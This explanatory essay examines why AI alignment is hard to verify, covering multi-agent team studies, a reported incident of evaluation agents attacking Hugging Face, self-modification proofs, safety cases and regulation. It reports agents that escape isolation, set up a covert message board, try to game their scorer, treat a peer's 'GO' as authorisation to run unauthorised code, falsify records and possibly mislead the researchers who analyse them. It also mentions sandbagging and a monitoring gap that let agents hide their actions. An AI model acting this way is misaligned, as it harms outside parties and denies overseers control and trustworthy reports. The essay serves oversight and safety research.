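Großmann's general claim is that "Alignment does not compose". He cites simulations by De Marzo and colleagues (2026) in which conformity could drive a population of agents from its default opinion to the opposite one. Bajaj and colleagues (2026) found that changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter a group's decision, even with the same models and prompts. Großmann argues that if people have to establish alignment again for the group, the guarantee for the individual agent did not carry over.

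*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks asked for a business proposal, and each was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. One of them, based on Countrywide Financial's $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending, asked how a regional bank could grow its profits. The other two were programming tasks. In one, agents built a system to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. In the other, they wrote a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

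An AI grader scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The researchers scored the software by running it and counting, for example, how many sepsis cases it missed. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
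|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in every setting. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the ethics gap on business proposals remained when the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from gave the teams an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72.

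The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a manager agent divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Second, agents with broader roles raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had already built a more balanced method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. A review like this does more harm than good if it makes everyone else less careful.

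With Opus 4.5, a better model, the gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared for business proposals and sepsis treatment. In the news task, both behaved better than before, but the gap stayed the same. The researchers found no general gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team. Teams can therefore behave worse than their members, at least on tasks chosen to set profit against ethics.

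Großmann cautions that none of these studies showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned beforehand. In the sample that people rated, the AI grader gave single agents an average of 0.85 for ethics, so they already had faults that a team could magnify. The company should still test the agents in the teams it will actually use. Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents and found that the structure made little difference, which is encouraging, but nobody knows whether that holds for 4,000 agents.

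### Seven hundred agents attack a company

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them found a way to leave a request for help where other agents could read it.

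METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this improvised message board and posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about how to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

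One agent became a coordinator and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach other agents something.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Many had recognised that the attack was outside their task. Peer pressure is one possible explanation. Another is that the agents made the same choice separately, since about 95% of those involved were copies of one model. The 90% figure also excludes agents that saw the board and left early.

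One exchange in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is better evidence of influence between agents. An agent about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message as permission, although its peer had no authority to give it. It replied, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", and continued. OpenAI could measure how often this happens by giving copies of the model the same opportunity with and without such messages.

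Some agents resisted. One called the others' actions "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. When another proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections, a peer vetoed the idea. A few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. But the group could carry on without the agents that dropped out, as long as enough others were willing.

The incident is not a clean example of aligned agents forming a misaligned group. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch and communicated without permission during a training run that contributed to the main model. The model also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products. Still, METR concluded that the agents together achieved things that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have, and a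 test of one agent in isolation would have missed that.

### How long people took to find out

According to OpenAI, agents left the first such note on 12 May, during training, and one internal team saw message-board activity in late May. The leaders who handled a service outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Their repairs accidentally erased it, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations. Agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July.

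Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion by AI agents on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were behind the intrusion, 12 days after the agents rebuilt the board and about eight weeks after somebody at OpenAI first saw such a board.

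Understanding the attack took longer still. Reading 70,000 messages and files at one a minute would take a person about seven months. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and mostly studied one week of activity. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many were millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to other AI agents.

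Those agents produced over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data. Others tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying and understate its deception. The agents used for this analysis also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents on the board, and METR could not rule out that they had misled the researchers on purpose. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test.

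The company's own agents could form a group just as quickly. Each agent's record of good behaviour would be little evidence of how the group would behave, and the group might finish what it was doing before people had read its messages.

### When a system rewrites itself

Agents can also change without help from their peers. Some of the company's agents may rewrite their own tools, and a future system might rewrite its whole program. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether such a change will affect a verdict about its safety. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which he had already applied to fixed systems.

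Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule, Φ, that turns any program into its next version. A program is stable if it and its next version both meet the safety requirement or both fail it. He assumes that what the next version does depends only on what the current one does, not on how the current one is written. He also assumes that a program that never produces output fails the requirement both before and after the change, and that at least one program meets the requirement before the change but fails it afterwards.

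The program without output is stable because it fails both times, while the program that passes and then fails is unstable. Since stability varies between programs and depends only on their behaviour, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is stable.

His example shows that the theorem may establish little about change itself. The requirement is that a program answers every possible input, and the rule Φ keeps only its answer to the input 0. He claims as a corollary that even when people know that the current version meets the requirement, no algorithm can predict whether the next one will. But in his example, any program that answers every input stops doing so after the change, so someone who knows that the current version complies can correctly predict that the next one won't. No algorithm can determine whether the current version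 complies, but that is again the problem of checking a fixed system.

A different example supports a weaker form of his claim. Suppose an agent contains an unused routine that the next update will switch on. The routine runs some program T and deletes the customer database if T stops. The current agent is harmless whatever T is, but the next version is harmless only if T runs forever. A method that could always predict whether such updates were safe would solve the halting problem. For some kinds of update, then, knowing that the current version is safe does not make it easier to judge the next one.

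### Letting in only the changes that pass

The theorem covers every program that a rule might produce, but a designer can decide which changes to allow. Suppose the agent may install a new version only with a proof that the new version never deletes the database, and a small fixed program checks the proof. If the original version is safe and the checker never accepts a false proof, then by induction every later version is safe too, and nobody has to predict what those versions will look like.

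A system can keep changing and still have a lasting guarantee. An agent that added one approved reply to its list every night would never stop changing, but it would be easy to prove that it never gained the ability to delete anything. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes too far when he argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have such a guarantee. He accepts that designers can restrict the permitted changes, require proofs, or stop the system after each change and check it again, but he regards these as sacrifices. Requiring proofs does mean that the agent must give up some good changes because it can't prove them safe. The company also has to keep the checker somewhere the agent can't modify it.

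Gumbau Mezquita's point about timing is stronger. If a new version starts work before its check is complete, it can do damage during what he calls an uncertified window. The company can avoid this by keeping the old version running until the new one passes, which is usually sensible. But if the update is meant to repair a dangerous fault, the company may have to stop the agents altogether while it checks the repair.

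Requirements that nobody can state formally, such as treating customers fairly, have to be rechecked with tests and audits, and the risk of missing a serious fault grows with the number of updates. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the check misses, the chance that at least one of 50 updates does so is about 39%. A check can also miss a fault because nobody thought to look for it. After the outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but the people in charge did not know that they needed to prevent a message board.

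### How long a fresh check takes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, 16 weeks later. Shen and colleagues' results appeared the following April. By then Opus 4.1, the model with the large gap, was eight months old, and Opus 4.5 had closed most of that gap in two of the three settings. Internal tests are faster, but a company that relied on published research would often be reading about a model it no longer used.

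The company's own check could be much faster, depending on whether a program or a person judges the results. To show with 95% confidence that a new model fails on fewer than one ticket in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If a program can judge the results and each test takes ten minutes, 1,000 computers could finish in five hours. If people need 15 minutes to judge each result, the judging takes 7,500 hours, which is four weeks' work for 47 people. With a new model every 16 weeks, the company would have to either keep its agents out of use for a quarter of the time or run them for that long on a model it had not finished checking.

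Audits are harder to schedule because nobody knows when they are complete. Investigators in the sandbagging exercise still misjudged most of the models after 240 person-hours, so repeating such an audit for every release would take a lot of skilled work without producing a reliable verdict.

### What aircraft and medical devices can teach

When engineers change aircraft software under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, they analyse which parts of the program the change could affect and verify those parts again instead of repeating every test. This works because they can trace which pieces of code use which others.

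Verification can stop being valid when people underestimate a change to the system. MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX, automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. An international review found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents for these changes. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and American regulators then grounded the model for 20 months.

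Medical regulators already oversee software that its makers expect to keep changing. America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-based device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application. This resembles Gumbau Mezquita's option of restricting which changes a system may undergo, except that the FDA plan relies on tests instead of proofs.

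The company could adopt much of this. It could give every combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions its own version number, and write down in advance which checks each kind of change needs. Giving the agents access to payments would then trigger a full review even if their code stayed the same, because the same mistake could do far more damage, as with MCAS.

Tracing the effects of a change would work for permissions and ordinary code, but not for the model itself. Further training adjusts parameters that contribute to many kinds of behaviour. The insecure-code experiment showed that training on one task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. An aircraft engineer who changes the cabin lighting can show that the flight controls don't depend on it, but a developer who trains a model to make better spreadsheets can't yet show that its honesty is unaffected, so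 she has to test its honesty again.

### When only the surroundings change

A system can stop meeting its specification when its surroundings change, even if nobody has altered the system. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in public. This is OpenAI's own measurement, but it shows that a verdict on a model may mean little without a description of its setting. A good result with the public set-up would have given little assurance about the internal evaluation.

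The company can watch for some changes of this kind. If it verified the agents on tickets from its own staff, a program could count how many tickets now come from customers and trigger a new check when the number passes a limit. Changes in what people want are harder to measure, particularly when the agents may have helped cause them.

Agents can also distort the evidence that a new check relies on. Großmann describes a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues (2018). When the system sent more police to an area, they observed more crime there, which led the system to send still more. The company's agents could cause a similar problem if they made the complaints page hard to find. Fewer customers would complain, and an evaluator who tested the agents on the next sample of tickets might conclude that the agents were treating customers better.

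## How should systems be overseen if alignment cannot be fully verified?

The company cannot show that its agents will never do serious harm, but it still has to decide what to let them do. People who agree that verification will stay incomplete disagree widely about how to respond. Some would stop building advanced AI. Others would police it, use only systems proved safe, prepare society for its effects, or deploy it gradually as the evidence improves. The right response also depends on how bad a failure could be and whether anyone could undo it.

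### What each camp concludes

Yampolskiy, Landry and Ellen conclude that people should not build AI they cannot control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann quotes this demand and objects that it treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all. If people can never do that, the halt would be permanent.

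Whether we should build a system we cannot verify depends on how bad its failures could be. Suppose an evaluator is 99% confident that a system is safe. She should probably use it if the worst failure would lose a day's work, but if the worst failure would be human extinction, a 1% chance is too high for almost any benefit. The case against building is therefore much stronger for machinery that rebuilds itself without people than for this year's coding agents.

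According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A ban would also require verification, because officials would have to determine which systems are too powerful for people to control. That is probably easier than establishing what a system would do with its power, but a model that underperforms on purpose could mislead them.

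Arvan argues in Scientific American that people can get adequate behaviour from AI only the way they get it from one another, through police, military and social practices. This fits badly with the rest of his argument. If a model might be waiting until it has power over humanity, a police force it expects to defeat will not deter it. And if people can learn which punishments work on a model, then observation tells them something about its future behaviour. Policing carries over best where it doesn't rely on deterrence, because a company can shut an agent down or take away its access whatever the agent wants. But police mostly act after someone has noticed a crime, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect its agents' message boards with an attack on another company.

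Some supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI would build only systems that people can prove safe. This makes sense when a provably safe system can do the task, such as when software must be unable to read a particular database. It is too strict as a general rule. Regulators approve medicines based on trials, not proof, and patients are better off for it.

Großmann proposes strengthening institutions and continuing to monitor how AI affects them, instead of relying on one-time certification. For example, many public offices can handle the comments and applications they receive only because writing hundreds of them used to take a lot of work. If agents start flooding an office, Großmann wants their developers and the office to respond together. He also wants whoever deploys an agent, or gives it resources, to remain identifiable and accountable. These measures would help even if every agent were aligned,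 since aligned agents can flood an office too. They work better against a backlog, which an office can clear, than against irreversible harm, such as a stranger learning a customer's medical history.

The laboratories accept confidence short of certainty and try to increase it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that aim to keep risks at "an acceptable level". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025, now under revision) rules out deploying a highly capable model until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Engineers handle the risks of aircraft in much the same way, so the approach is reasonable in principle. The difficulty is that OpenAI itself decides what counts as sufficient. Under the framework, an internal group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of its board oversees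 the decisions.

In an example of this approach from July 2026, OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Learning from failures in this way is sensible as long as people can recover from the first one.

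### A safety case, worked through

A degree of confidence in a system is easier to criticise when someone writes down the reasons for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers became interested in them.

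Suppose the company wants 100 of its agents to edit its public help pages without a person approving each change. The manager claims that the agents will not expose customer records and that a seriously wrong page will rarely stay up for more than an hour. Her argument has three parts.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach customer records | A program checked every chain of permissions | Staff might paste a record into a ticket |
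| Fewer than one change in 10,000 makes a page seriously wrong | Reviewers found no such change in 30,000 replayed tickets | The agents may have recognised the replay, or new tickets may differ |
| Staff find and undo at least 95% of seriously wrong pages within an hour | They caught all 60 errors that an auditor planted | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones |

At 50 changes each, the agents make 5,000 changes a day. If the second part holds, at most one serious error appears every two days on average. If the third part also holds, staff miss no more than one in 20 of those errors, or about one every 40 days. The manager can be 95% confident in each figure, and so at least 90% confident that both hold, provided the doubts in the last column don't matter.

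One missed error every 40 days may be fine for help pages but would be unacceptable for payments, even with the same evidence. Writing the argument out also shows the company where to focus its effort. Replaying another 30,000 tickets would not help with pasted records, but a filter that removes customer details from tickets might.

An argument about a more capable model would have less to rely on. In safety-case sketches published in 2024, Anthropic imagined a model whose developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform in tests, or undermine monitoring. For such a model, the second row of the table would be worth very little unless the developers had some other reason to trust the test results.

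### Safety cases before training

Agents can do damage before anyone deploys them, as OpenAI's did in July. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

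Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Those in charge of the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists further guidelines. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents did and track how often a model recognises tests. They would also hide the model's written reasoning from the automatic graders that reward the model, so that training doesn't teach it to evade monitoring of its reasoning.

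People can do most of this, and the automatic pause is especially useful because it works when staff are asleep or overwhelmed. The vetoes are a weaker protection, since everyone who holds one works for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It said these requirements slowed the company's releases, and that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

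Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, as well as model cards that describe each model and its test results. Together these run to hundreds of pages. But in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads the remark as conceding that a long report isn't necessarily a complete one. She is right, because a 500-page report can leave out the one test that failed, and an outsider who sees only the report has no way to know.

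### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators from independent organisations such as METR, so that outsiders could see what the company sees. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Amodei compares the evaluators to regulators who work alongside employees inside banks.

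That month, the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged that his company would match the commitment. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Neither a company's own staff nor a handful of outside evaluators can read everything the company produces. But the evaluators can choose what to examine, instead of leaving that choice to the company. They can also check whether the company does what its safety case describes, such as stopping a run when an alert goes unanswered.

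An earlier pilot review at OpenAI shows why outside evaluators may need to stay after reporting their findings. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Evaluators still working there could promptly test the repairs by trying to exploit the weaknesses again.

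### Matching machines' work to people's time

The company doesn't have to accept the pace at which its agents can work. If people must review some of what the agents do, the arrangement is sustainable only when

agents × actions per agent × share needing review × time per review ≤ reviewers × working time.

Suppose that 5% of the 200,000 daily changes do something irreversible, such as sending a payment or an email to a customer. At 15 minutes each, reviewing these 10,000 changes takes 2,500 hours, or 313 people working eight hours. If the company has only 100 reviewers, they can handle 3,200 changes a day. To review every irreversible change, the company could cut the number of agents from 4,000 to 1,280, or keep all of them and narrow their permissions until only 1.6% of their changes are irreversible.

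A small redesign can make some actions reversible. When an agent deletes a file, the software can move the file to a store that keeps it for 30 days. Payments can wait overnight in a queue. These delays help only if someone reviews the actions before they become final.

Agents can also keep working until something looks wrong. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether to let the work continue. OpenAI can also halt its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In 35 seconds, the company's agents would submit about 80 more changes. It would take 100 reviewers about 15 minutes to check those, so most of the danger comes from what the agents do before anyone orders them to stop.

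New models arrive faster than people can check them. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, according to the Greek site InfoCom (*Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). The company's own check of a new model includes 30,000 results for people to judge and takes 7,500 hours. That would require about 94 people to finish in 14 days, or 22 to finish in 60. A short wait may therefore be enough for tests that programs can score, but not for judgements that only people can make.

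### A year of pauses

Developers slowed down several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, to gather "more evidence of alignment". On 20 September, a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with internet access cut off.

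Amodei's September essay called for a deliberate, industry-wide slowdown in three steps. The first was embedded evaluators. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this because competition law restricts such agreements. The third was to seek coordination with authoritarian governments while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

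Infobae objected that Anthropic had promised to let others watch it but had not promised to slow down on its own. Since then it has slowed down a little. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. More than 100 additional employees were to join that work. But Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models during the autumn. Anthropic released two in November.

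### The case against slowing down

President Trump argues that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up. Amodei takes the same danger seriously. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, repeats his estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to half of that lead. A wait for every model would eliminate the lead after two to four models, unless China slowed down too. This calculation overstates the loss, because other research would continue during each wait, but it shows why Amodei combines his waiting period with tighter export controls. If those controls failed, the slowdown could leave the most capable systems with the developers who had taken the least care.

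Another objection concerns who would have the power to stop a model. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials in charge of it. He also expects the largest laboratories, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and keep out competitors. These are reasonable worries about any licensing system, and Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit if smaller rivals could not meet the requirements. But these worries are more about how to write the rules than whether to have any. Congress could, for instance, set a time limit on any order to halt a model and let the developer appeal.

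Delay also postpones benefits, including medical ones, and can postpone learning. OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model by using it, after its tests had missed them. Amodei himself calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. The value of learning from use is a good argument against stopping all use of new models, but a weaker one against keeping deployments small, since OpenAI found those failures through limited internal use.

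People who want a ban think Amodei concedes too much. He replies that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That leaves Anthropic to judge when the evidence justifies stopping, while it competes with companies that may judge differently. A slower pace is worthwhile only if developers use the time to check what they would otherwise have skipped, and outsiders need to be able to see whether they did.

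### What the law asks of people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their relevant capacities and limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

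A person can press a stop button, and a recruiter who sees 30 applications a day can overrule a bad recommendation. But if the system sorts 10,000 a day, she cannot form her own view of each one. The article requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, but it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee, so an employer could put her name on 10,000 decisions she never read. No one can list every limitation of a large language model, but an employer could still meet the requirement honestly by telling the recruiter which errors testers have measured and giving her few enough cases to think about each one.

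American states have concentrated on the developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If a developer replaces its model every 16 weeks, an annual audit of one model would soon be out of date. Auditors could more usefully examine practices that continue from one model to the next, such as whether the developer keeps complete logs and acts on its alerts. California's auditor registry deals with who does such work. Officials can check an auditor's qualifications and independence from clients, but they would have to test her on models with planted faults to learn whether she can find a hidden objective.

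Oversight also depends on which systems the rules cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's and the EU's rules, covers models deployed externally and only some internal uses. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation. Amodei therefore wants American law to require risk assessments for internal training and use as well.

Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Companies can do all of this, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it but argued that even one company backing out of its promises could endanger the public.

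Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has asked Congress to let the government block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass a threshold before its safeguards are strong enough. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. But Democrats take control of both houses in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a law even if the White House is unenthusiastic.

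To apply such a law, officials would need a measure of capability that they could check. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that, hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower perplexity means better prediction. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning.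 OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check, so for now officials would have to rely on the developer to tell them whether a model had crossed a threshold.
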